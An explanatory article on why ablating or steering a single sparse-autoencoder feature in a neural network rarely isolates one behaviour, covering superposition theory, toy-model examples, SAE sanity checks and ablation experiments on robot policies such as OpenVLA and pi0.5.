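# Why editing one feature in a neural network seldom isolates one behaviour

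## Features, edits and what it takes to isolate one behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe its aim as reverse-engineering the network's learned numbers into steps that a person can follow. A standard experiment changes one internal component while the network runs and records what happens to the output. Suppose an experimenter switches off one component of a network that controls a robot, and the robot stops picking up bowls. The same edit may also have stopped the robot from opening drawers, but an experimenter who tested only bowls would miss this and might label the component "bowl-grasping". Edits of this kind usually change more than one behaviour, partly because of how networks store information and partly because of the edit itself.

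### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at one layer for one input position, such as a token. A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number. Other networks work the same way on other inputs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

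An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of change to all the numbers at once, such as raising the first by 0.2, lowering the second by 0.1, and so on. Moving an activation along a direction means adding some multiple of that pattern to it.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. Layers seldom erase anything from the stream, so what one layer contributes remains available to every later layer. An experimenter can therefore alter the stream at one point and let the rest of the network run as usual. But every later component that takes input from the stream receives the altered version, and the experimenter cannot control which of them use the change.

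Single neurons are poor units of analysis. Sawant and Krejčí explain that one neuron may respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated words, images or ideas. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation h and produces a long list of strengths z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction dᵢ for each strength and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

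ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while limiting the number of non-zero strengths. Older SAEs limit that number with a penalty on the strengths; Jin and colleagues use a rule that keeps about 64 strengths per activation and sets the rest to zero.

A *feature* is one unit of this learned dictionary. It has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ that varies from input to input. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), a dictionary usually has between two and more than a hundred times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Jin and colleagues gave OpenVLA a dictionary of 32,768 features, eight times the size of its activations, but for a second robot policy, π0.5, they used dictionaries no larger than the activations.

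Some features look like single concepts. Anthropic found one in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, among other inputs. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately from few parts. Whether a given feature matches one human concept has to be tested separately.

The rebuilt activation ĥ also never quite matches the original h. The difference, h − ĥ, is the *reconstruction error*, and even a small error can do great damage. Jin and colleagues trained an SAE at layer 16 of OpenVLA that captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations. When they ran the robot with ĥ in place of h, its success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. At layer 31, close to the output, 34.8% remained, and π0.5 tolerated the replacement at every layer they tried. A sensible edit therefore keeps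 h and adds only the intended change.

### Two ways to edit a feature

The first edit multiplies the strength of feature i by a factor a. Jin and colleagues decode the old list of strengths and the new one, take the difference, and add it to the original activation. Every feature that kept its strength cancels out of the difference, which leaves

h′ = h + (a − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

where h is the activation before the edit, h′ the activation after it, zᵢ the strength of the feature on this input and dᵢ its direction. With a = 1 nothing happens. With a = 0 the formula becomes h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ, which removes the feature's contribution altogether; this is *ablation*. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the feature and values above 1 amplify it. If the feature has strength 6 and a is 0.5, the edit subtracts 3dᵢ.

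The second edit is *steering*, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + c dᵢ

The experimenter chooses the coefficient c, and the edit no longer depends on zᵢ. Scaling has no effect on an input where the feature is inactive, because zᵢ is zero, whereas steering applies the same change to every input.

A variant fixes the feature at a chosen value v, so that h′ = h + (v − zᵢ) dᵢ. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) use it in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, setting v to a multiple of the feature's highest strength on their training text. Duan (2026) avoids it in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* because the same value can suppress the feature where it was already strong and amplify it where it was weak. Duan instead adds the direction with c = 1.

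*Edit strength* means how far an edit moves the activation. Researchers usually report it as a or c, but equal values don't always mean equal distances. Under scaling, the distance is |a − 1| times zᵢ times the length of dᵢ, so one ablation can move the activation slightly and another can move it far, even though both have a = 0.

An edit to a feature is exact only at the point where the experimenter makes it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's next-token scores. The change at the edited layer always lay along the same direction, but the changes at the output rarely did, because the later layers had processed the edited activation together with the rest of the prompt.

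### What the usual experiment infers

Jin and colleagues ran a typical experiment on OpenVLA. They collected recordings of the robot doing simulated table-top tasks and picked out recurring events, such as a grasp or a release. They scored every active feature by how sharply its strength changed around those events, then ablated each of the top five separately and counted how often the robot still completed its task. Average success fell from 68.0% to 48.8%.

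Naming a feature after the event at which it scored highest, such as calling it "the grasping feature", combines three separate claims: that the feature is active during the grasp, that the grasp depends on the feature, and that nothing else depends on the feature.

The ranking supports the first claim but little else. Researchers had already found this limit with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in an activation. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but as Sawant and Krejčí point out, it doesn't show how the model uses the information to produce an output, and the model may not use it at all. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Arad and colleagues, who found that few features both detect a concept in the input and control it in the output.

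The ablation is evidence that performance depends on the feature, because the experimenter changed only that feature and performance changed. No change would have been weaker evidence of independence, because other features could have carried the same information. The fall in the success rate shows that finishing the task depends on the feature, but it doesn't show that the grasp itself does.

The experiment measured only one kind of performance, so it cannot show whether the edit affected others. A bigger drop would not settle this either, because an edit that cuts success on one task to zero may do the same on every task. Jin and colleagues write that their ablations show that changing a feature can change what the policy does, but do not establish that the feature alone produces the behaviour assigned to it.

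### What isolation requires

The variable an experimenter wants to change alone is a *behavioural factor*: how high the arm lifts a bowl, say, or which language a chatbot answers in. Any change in a behaviour that the edit was not meant to touch is an *off-target effect*. To say that an edit isolates one behaviour, a researcher needs evidence that

1. the target behaviour changes in the intended way;
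2. other behaviours do not change;
3. a comparable edit to a random feature or direction does not do the same;
4. the model stays in a normal state, with activations like those it produces on ordinary inputs.

RAVEL, a benchmark that Hoang and colleagues use, tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others. For example, a model completes a sentence about which country Paris is in, and the experimenter replaces part of its internal representation with the corresponding part from a matching sentence about Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "Japan" for Paris but its answers about the city's language and continent don't change. An edit that made the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect would also produce "Japan", but it would fail the test because those other answers would change too.

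*Specificity* is the degree to which an edit changes its target and leaves other behaviours alone. Mueller and colleagues give it a number, under the name of selectivity. They work with sentences that vary in four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain), steer the feature most closely tied to one of them, and use probes at the model's final layer to measure how far each concept moves:

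selectivity = |change in the target concept| ÷ sum of |changes in the other concepts|

If the target moves by 2 and the others move by 4 in total, selectivity is 0.5. At a score of 1, the target has moved as far as everything else combined, so the edit is still not clean. The score has no upper limit. A companion measure, independence, measures whether a concept moves mainly when the experimenter steers its own feature or also when the experimenter steers the features of other concepts.

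Any score of this kind depends on which other behaviours someone chose to measure. An edit could be highly selective among those four concepts and still ruin the model's arithmetic. Duan instead counts how many features at a later layer change by more than a set threshold, relative to the size of the edit's effect on the output. This can catch changes nobody thought to test for, but a feature can change inside the model without changing the model's behaviour.

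The word "comparable" matters in the third requirement because most features are silent on most inputs, and ablating a silent feature changes nothing. A random feature drawn from the whole dictionary may therefore look harmless only because it was inactive. Hoang and colleagues guard against this by choosing random sets with the same number of features as the target set and with similar frequency and strength of activation. In one of their comparisons, Jin and colleagues instead measure how far the SAE edit moves the activation at each step and move it the same distance in another direction.

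### Other explanations for a drop in performance

A drop in performance after an edit has several possible explanations. One is that the feature produces the behaviour being tested. The feature may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to, or drives, several unrelated things. Or it may be a *shared feature*, which performs one function that many tasks need.

An old house can have both polysemantic and shared controls. A wall switch that works the porch light and the kitchen fan is polysemantic, because the two are unrelated. The valve on the water main has a single job, but it is shared, so closing it stops the shower, the dishwasher and the garden hose. Someone who tested only the shower might well label it "shower valve".

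A better SAE might split a polysemantic feature into its separate meanings, but this wouldn't help when several behaviours rely on the same concept. Even a perfect dictionary, with one concept per feature, would still contain features that several behaviours share. Changing just one of those behaviours requires an edit further downstream, to a component that serves only that behaviour, and the network may not have one.

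The two cases look alike because in both the edit damages more than one behaviour. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask what the damaged behaviours have in common, and whether they count as "unrelated" is partly a matter of judgement. Hoang and colleagues offer a plausible case of sharing. In one of their tasks, a language model has to find an earlier run of random words in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. In another, it has to spot trigger words and give the label that the prompt attached to them. With one type of SAE, they found five features that were active on at least 90% of the examples of the copying task, and nine for the labelling task. Four features were in both sets, which gives the reported overlap of 0.40. Both tasks involve looking something up earlier in the prompt, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that the common features may support this lookup. Activity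 alone cannot show that they do, because a feature that is active at the end of almost any prompt would also meet the 90% threshold.

A third possibility is that the edit produced an off-distribution activation, one unlike those the model computes on ordinary inputs, and that the later layers handle it badly. This explanation has little to do with what the feature means. There is reason to suspect it when edits are strong. In their main steering test, for example, Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times the highest strength it had reached on their training text.

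A robot completes a task only if a long series of movements goes right, so almost any disturbance counts as failure under a yes-or-no score for completion. If a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes about 90% of its attempts. If an edit makes every step slightly clumsier, lowering that rate to 93%, the robot finishes fewer than half, even though the edit affects grasping no more than any other step. The score can also hide real effects. Jin and colleagues compared the arm's path with and without an edit in cases where the robot succeeded both times. Ablating features that ranked highly for recurring events shifted the path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for random features.

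These explanations can also both be true. A feature may serve several tasks, and fully ablating it may also push the activation outside its usual range. The drop in success then has two causes, and we cannot tell from the number of completed tasks how much each contributes.

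## Theory and toy models: how one direction affects several behaviours

Under superposition, some of the directions in which a network stores concepts overlap, so a change along one direction is also a smaller change along others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to inspect completely and worked out when such overlap pays off. The input to one of these networks is a list of invented concepts, each either absent (0) or present with a strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list, x, into a shorter list h, its activation, and then tries to rebuild the original:

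h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one concept. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the *projection* of the activation onto each direction. For a direction of length 1, this is how far the activation extends along it. The biases b are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Why sparse concepts can share dimensions

A network that has to represent two concepts with a single number could store the first and ignore the second. It could also give them opposite signs, so that 0.7 means the first concept is present at strength 0.7 and −0.7 means the second is. This fails only when both concepts are present, because they then cancel out. If each occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both occur together on only 0.25%, whereas ignoring the second concept would cause errors on 5%. Sparse concepts, meaning those absent from most inputs, can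 therefore share a dimension with few errors.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing with five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network stored the two most important ones in their own dimensions and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

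The cost of sharing is *interference*: a concept that is present produces a non-zero reading for one that is absent. If we leave out the ReLU, the network's error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum falls as the network stores more concepts. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, and it makes no difference whether the overlap is positive or negative. In this version it never pays to store more concepts than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, and with one concept present at full strength, the second sum becomes

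Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlap now does no harm, because the ReLU turns the negative reading it produces into zero, the correct answer. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. For example, neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false reading. Larger positive overlaps are more likely to corrupt the output, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the term "harmful interference" only for this case. Overlaps also grow as a network packs more concepts into the same number of dimensions, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes for the same kind of toy network.

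All of this protects the network only on inputs like those it was trained on. An edit can produce combinations of concepts that no input produces, such as one in which a concept has a negative strength.

Whether concepts overlap also depends on whether they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put concepts that occur together at right angles, and those that never do in opposite directions. Suppose a language model stored "this is Python code" and "this is a wedding speech" as opposites. Subtracting enough of the code direction from the activation would then activate the wedding speech concept. An experimenter who checked only other programming behaviours for side effects might find none, because programming concepts occur together and their directions would hardly overlap.

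### A worked example with three directions

The best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse concepts in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. The three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. Suppose a later layer has one detector for each concept, and each detector fires when the projection onto its direction exceeds 0.3.

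| Activation | Projection on d₁ | Projection on d₂ | Projection on d₃ | Detectors that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ (concept 1 present) | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.4 d₁ | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| −2 d₁ | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.5 d₁ + 0.5 d₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | none |
| 0.5 d₂ | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 |

The arrangement works well in ordinary use because when concept 1 is present, the other two detectors get negative readings and stay off. If an experimenter starts from a zero activation and steers against concept 1 with a coefficient of −0.4, each of the other two projections is −0.4 × −0.5 = 0.2, and no detector turns on. With a coefficient of −2, those projections reach 1.0, and those two detectors turn on even though their concepts are absent from the input.

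The detectors are working correctly here. The three directions sum to zero, so −2d₁ is the same activation as 2d₂ + 2d₃. Later layers therefore receive the same input whether the edit subtracts concept 1 or adds the other two concepts.

The last two rows show that ablation can have a side effect even when the experimenter removes exactly the amount of a concept that is present. Concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 0.5, and each lowers the other's reading to 0.25, just under the threshold. Removing concept 1 raises the reading for concept 2 to 0.5, so concept 2's detector fires. The experimenter might conclude that concept 1 normally suppresses the behaviour tied to concept 2, though the only mechanism for this is the overlap.

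### From three directions to thousands

A large model has far more dimensions than a toy model. The OpenVLA dictionary has 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions. If these directions were random and of length 1, the squared projection of one onto another would average 1/4,096. A unit edit along one direction would then have squared projections onto the others totalling 32,767 ÷ 4,096, or about 8, compared with 1 on the edited direction itself. But the typical projection onto any one of the others would be only 1/64, or about 0.016.

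Whether that matters depends on the edit's coefficient. If a detector still fires above 0.3 and the activation again starts at zero, the projections follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64 of the coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, no unrelated detector comes close to firing. At 5 we would expect about two to fire, and at 10 about 900. The number rises so sharply between 5 and 10 because the threshold moves from about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.9, and much more of the bell curve lies beyond it.

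Real features are not random directions, so these counts are not predictions. Some overlap is still unavoidable. For this many directions of length 1, the average total cannot fall below 32,768 ÷ 4,096 − 1 = 7 in any arrangement, but the overlap can be distributed differently. If related features cluster, an edit affects a few neighbours strongly and leaves most other features alone. Depending on the neighbours, that could be better or worse than affecting many features slightly. Actual activations are also far from zero and already close to some thresholds, so a small edit may be enough to cross them.

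### The first-order rule

The example assumed that each detector simply measures a projection. In a real network, many layers may separate the edit from the feature it disturbs, but there is a more general rule. Let φⱼ(h) be the strength of a later feature j when the activation at the edited layer is h. Its gradient, ∇φⱼ(h), lists how fast that strength rises as each number in h rises. Steering adds c times the direction dᵢ. Multiplying the change in each number by the corresponding rate and adding everything up gives

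φⱼ(h + c dᵢ) − φⱼ(h) ≈ c ∇φⱼ(h) · dᵢ

The change in feature j is therefore about the edit strength c times the dot product of feature j's gradient with the edited direction. For an ablation, c is −zᵢ, the negative of the edited feature's strength. Duan states this rule for small perturbations and uses it to choose feature properties that might predict side effects.

Two features whose directions are at right angles at the edited layer can still affect each other, because a later layer may use one to compute the other. The gradient captures this dependence because it includes everything the later layers do. When many later features depend on a shared feature, many gradients have a sizeable dot product with its direction. Accidental overlap also produces sizeable dot products, so we can predict from a large one that an edit will disturb feature j, but we can't tell whether the connection is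 useful to the network.

In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that exist only as a by-product of superposition. They have come to see these connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on one example.

The gradient also changes with h, so the same edit can have different effects in different prompts, as Hoang and colleagues found.

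The rule becomes inaccurate when the edit is large enough to change the gradient. The first term it omits grows with the square of c, so doubling the edit strength doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the error from that term. Thresholds can cause sharper failures. In the three-direction example, suppose a detector's output is the amount by which the projection exceeds 0.3. At zero activation, a small change leaves every detector off, so the gradient is zero and the rule predicts no effect at any strength. As c decreases from zero, this is correct until c reaches −0.6. At −2, the detectors for the two absent concepts each have an output of 0.7. The rule can also overestimate an effect. If a feature has a strength of 0.2 and the formula predicts a fall of 0.5, the actual fall is only 0.2, because most SAE features cannot go below zero.

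A researcher who measures small edits and multiplies up to a large one may therefore miss most of the side effects.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the true directions?

So far the experimenter has known each concept's direction. In practice the direction comes from an SAE, and it may not match any that the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features per activation, so the SAEs' size and sparsity matched the data.

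In one version of the test, every true concept was equally common. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

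The second version made some concepts much more common than others, as in real data. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them for the most common concepts. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that aren't the true ones. The artificial concepts occurred independently, which is unrealistic, but TopK again matched the true directions best on a separate benchmark with correlated concepts.

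Even a cosine of 0.8 between the steering direction and the true direction is a loose match for editing. A unit vector with a component of 0.8 along the true direction also has a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Steering with a coefficient of 5 therefore moves the activation 4 units along the true direction and 3 units at right angles to it. Whether those 3 units do harm depends on which later features are sensitive to them.

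No one knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach there. They trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random and compared them with ordinary ones. If a test really measures whether an SAE has found meaningful features, the ordinary SAE should win easily. They used three kinds of partly random dictionary:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. Training can still adjust when each feature becomes active.
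- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting value stays at or above 0.8.
- The *frozen encoder* fixes at random the pattern that each feature responds to. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the direction.

The main comparison used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features:

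| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best feature at detecting a concept | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also asked a language model to describe each of 200 randomly chosen features and to predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

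The editing score comes from RAVEL, the benchmark of edits to facts about cities. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 and the freely trained one 0.72. This difference is well within the variation between training runs, so training the directions freely gave no measurable advantage. The result weakens the common argument that an SAE must have found the model's real features because edits made with it work. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

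However, the soft-frozen directions are only partly random. By the same arithmetic as before, a cosine of 0.8 with a random starting value allows a learned part of length 0.6. If that part points along a real concept, an edit can move the concept, while the random part spreads thinly over thousands of other directions. The frozen decoder is a stricter test because training cannot improve its directions at all, and its editing score was much lower, at 0.55.

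Even 0.55 probably overstates its performance. RAVEL averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. This baseline matters even more at layer 19 of the same model and in Llama-3-8B, where the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The partly random ones came close to those scores, but no dictionary did much better than an edit with no effect.

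The frozen decoder was nearly as good as the trained dictionary at detecting concepts, which depends only on when a feature is active, but much worse at editing, which depends on the feature's direction. A description based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen when someone steers with it.

These comparisons don't settle how good the best individual features are, so someone with one promising feature still has to test it. The interpretability score is an average over randomly chosen features, and a dictionary could contain a few hundred excellent ones without raising it much. The RAVEL edit trains a mask to choose which of the dictionary's feature strengths to copy from one city to another, so it tests a combination of features, which may work well even if every feature in it is impure.

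### Features that fire separately and write the same thing

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two features from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, another small language model. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "my" and "whose", so an experimenter would probably label them as different. In the sample, the first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57, with only 7 positions in common. Yet the cosine between their directions is 0.74.

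To test whether the two directions had the same effect, Zhang and Wang steered with each one at positions where neither feature was naturally active. Both edits raised the model's score for the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the overall patterns of change had a cosine similarity of 0.94. They call this *feature sharding*, meaning that the dictionary splits one direction among several features, each with its own trigger. Ablating the "the" feature would leave the same contribution in place wherever the possessive feature supplied it, and steering with either would have nearly the same side effects. This is one clear case, but probably not an isolated one, since about a fifth of the feature pairs with similar directions were active at largely separate positions.

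Zhang and Wang also examined more than 600 SAEs to see whether such problems affect the features that matter most. They ranked features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total feature strength in an activation. To test a feature's description, they gave a language model three texts that activated the feature at low, medium and high strength and asked it to order them. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

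The gap is small. It appeared in 65% of the SAEs and was not statistically significant for two of the seven designs. The evidence on duplication is stronger. Two features counted as near-duplicates when the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. In the typical SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate connections per feature as the average active feature.

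Both results matter for editing because ablating a strong feature moves the activation further than ablating a weak one, so the largest ablations tend to involve features with slightly worse descriptions and more duplicates. But dominance measures how much of the activation a feature accounts for, not how much the model's behaviour depends on it, and this survey didn't measure the side effects of editing.

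### Overlap in trained language models

The theory predicts that steering along one feature also promotes an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with it. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this on 660 target features across Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. For each target, they picked features with largely unrelated descriptions whose directions overlapped with the target's to varying degrees. They steered along these features and measured how far the model's next-word predictions shifted towards words typical of the target.

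The shift was larger when the directions overlapped more, even after Gong and colleagues controlled for how similar the two descriptions were. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. They also adjusted the strength of each edit within a wide range, looking for a large effect that left the output coherent. Their results are therefore better evidence of how far an unrelated feature can push a behaviour than of what an edit of ordinary strength would do.

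A second method suggests that overlap between SAE directions isn't the whole explanation. It replaces a feature's SAE direction with the gradient of a word that strongly activates the feature, computed with respect to the layer's activations. Steering along this gradient had effects about ten times as large, but the amount of overlap no longer made much difference, and the target's own gradient worked less well than those of the unrelated features.

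They then tested whether the same pairings appeared in larger models. They took features that overlapped in both small models, collected short pieces of text that strongly activated them, and added these to the start of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B. An attempt succeeded if words of the target type entered the model's 30 most likely next words. For place names in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the success rate was 37.2% with text about places, 28.2% with text from strongly overlapping features and 24.5% with text from random features. For science words in Gemma, the rates for overlapping and random features were almost the same, at 20.4% and 20.2%. Several other types of target also showed little transfer.

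The transfer therefore occurs for some kinds of target, but it is mostly small. Text also changes many features at once, so using it isn't equivalent to editing one feature. Models trained on similar text could respond alike because they have learned the same word associations, even if their internal directions overlap differently.

Gong and colleagues edited single neurons in the two small models and found that neurons tied to more features generally had a greater influence on the output. The exceptions were a few neurons tied to more than 500 features. Switching these off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections, but amplifying them had a far larger effect, so ablation alone would have made them seem fairly harmless.

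Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks that correlations in the data strongly influence which concepts share dimensions, so two models trained on similar text should develop some of the same overlaps. But correlated concepts may also be related in meaning. Gong and colleagues had two language models look for hidden connections in 459,229 overlapping pairs, and at least one found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a model chose which of two equally dissimilar pairs was more closely related. It picked the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the supposedly accidental overlap may therefore reflect something the models have learned about the world.

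This question can be answered in a toy network because the experimenter invented the concepts and knows which ones are related. Nobody knows this for all the concepts in a large model. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were also simpler: in most experiments they only had to rebuild their input, and they used the same directions to store a concept and to recover it. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly a quirk of the set-up. Their work shows that superposition can exist, and the three-direction example shows that overlap alone is enough to cause off-target effects. Neither shows what share of the off-target effects in a large model comes from overlap.

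One pair that Gong and colleagues found links Beethoven with expressions of frustration and suffering. Neither language model they used as a judge found a connection, but Gong and colleagues point out that Beethoven went deaf and that texts about him may often mention his despair. If steering a "Beethoven" feature made a model write about suffering, the two directions might merely overlap, or the model might have learned something about the composer's life.

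## Robot policies: suppressing a feature on its own task and on others

A direct way to test a feature's specificity is to ablate it on the task it was chosen for, then on a different task. If only the first task depends on the feature, performance on the second should not change. Jin and colleagues ran this test on robot policies, the networks that turn a robot's observations into its next movement. Robots suit the test well because a simulator can score thousands of attempts automatically. But each movement changes what the robot's cameras record next, so an early mistake can grow into a complete failure.

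### Two policies and forty tasks

OpenVLA is a single transformer that generates each movement as seven tokens, and each token represents one of 256 levels. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has two parts. The *backbone*, a vision-language model called PaliGemma, processes the camera images and the instruction. The *action expert*, a narrower network, uses the backbone's activations to generate a series of movements as continuous numbers.

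The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each: LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10. Typical instructions are to put a black bowl on a plate, put cream cheese in a basket or turn on a stove. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal use the same scene and objects, so they differ only in the instruction. Without edits, OpenVLA completed 68.0% of its attempts and π0.5 completed about 96%.

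### Four ways to choose a feature

To find events without relying on the SAE, Jin and colleagues approximated the path of the robot's hand with as few straight lines as possible while staying within a set distance of the real path. They treated the points where the lines met as key moments. There were about four per attempt in three of the suites, and six or seven in LIBERO-10. They grouped the moments within each task by camera image, arm position and progress through the task, and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the attempts. A group might correspond to closing the gripper on a bowl.

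They then compared four rankings of features:

- The *event-aligned* ranking looks at five time steps on either side of each event. It gives a high score to a feature whose strength briefly spikes, steps up or steps down at the event.
- The *window-mean* ranking uses a feature's average strength in the same windows and ignores the shape of the change.
- The *task-mean* ranking uses its average strength over all attempts.
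- The *random-alive* ranking, a control, picks features at random from those that were active in at least one attempt and that no other ranking had selected.

A feature that is strong but constant scores zero on the event-aligned ranking and high on the window-mean and task-mean rankings. In OpenVLA, the features chosen by the two mean rankings overlapped by 95%, while those chosen by the event-aligned ranking overlapped with either set by only 5%.

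The event-aligned ranking also averages each feature's score over all the recurring events in a suite. This favours features that respond at many events in many tasks over one that responds strongly at a single event, so the features it selects are more likely to be shared across tasks.

The ablations kept the SAE's reconstruction error. This was essential for OpenVLA, which did so badly whenever the SAE's version replaced the original activation.

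### What ablation did at each site

Jin and colleagues ablated the top five features from each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time. The table gives the average drop in success rate, in percentage points. For the backbone, it gives the range over four layers.

| Site | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random-alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | none |
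| π0.5 backbone, layers 0 to 16 | 0.7 to 2.7 | 0 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 2.8 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 8.1 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 7.1 |

The OpenVLA figures are relative to the unedited success rate of 68.0%. For this comparison, Jin and colleagues use a baseline of 70.0%, so the event-aligned loss is 21.2 points and the random loss is 1.3 points.

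The OpenVLA results are the clearest evidence that the choice of feature matters. Ablating the event-aligned features lowered performance by 19.2 points, nearly all of it from the top three. Ablating the features ranked highest by window mean or task mean lowered it by only about 4 points, although these are the strongest features and ablating them probably moves the activation further. The size of the edit is therefore unlikely to explain the larger loss.

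The effect of ablating features also depends on where it is done. In a smaller comparison on LIBERO-Spatial, Jin and colleagues ablated features at two sites in layer 31: the output of the layer's last component, before it joins the residual stream, and the residual stream just after. The unedited policy succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ablating the top five features lowered average success to 75.2% at the first site and 51.6% at the second. They chose the second site because its effects were large enough to measure. That is sensible for finding features that matter, but the residual stream there also contains the contributions of every earlier layer, so it isn't an obvious place to look for an edit with few side effects.

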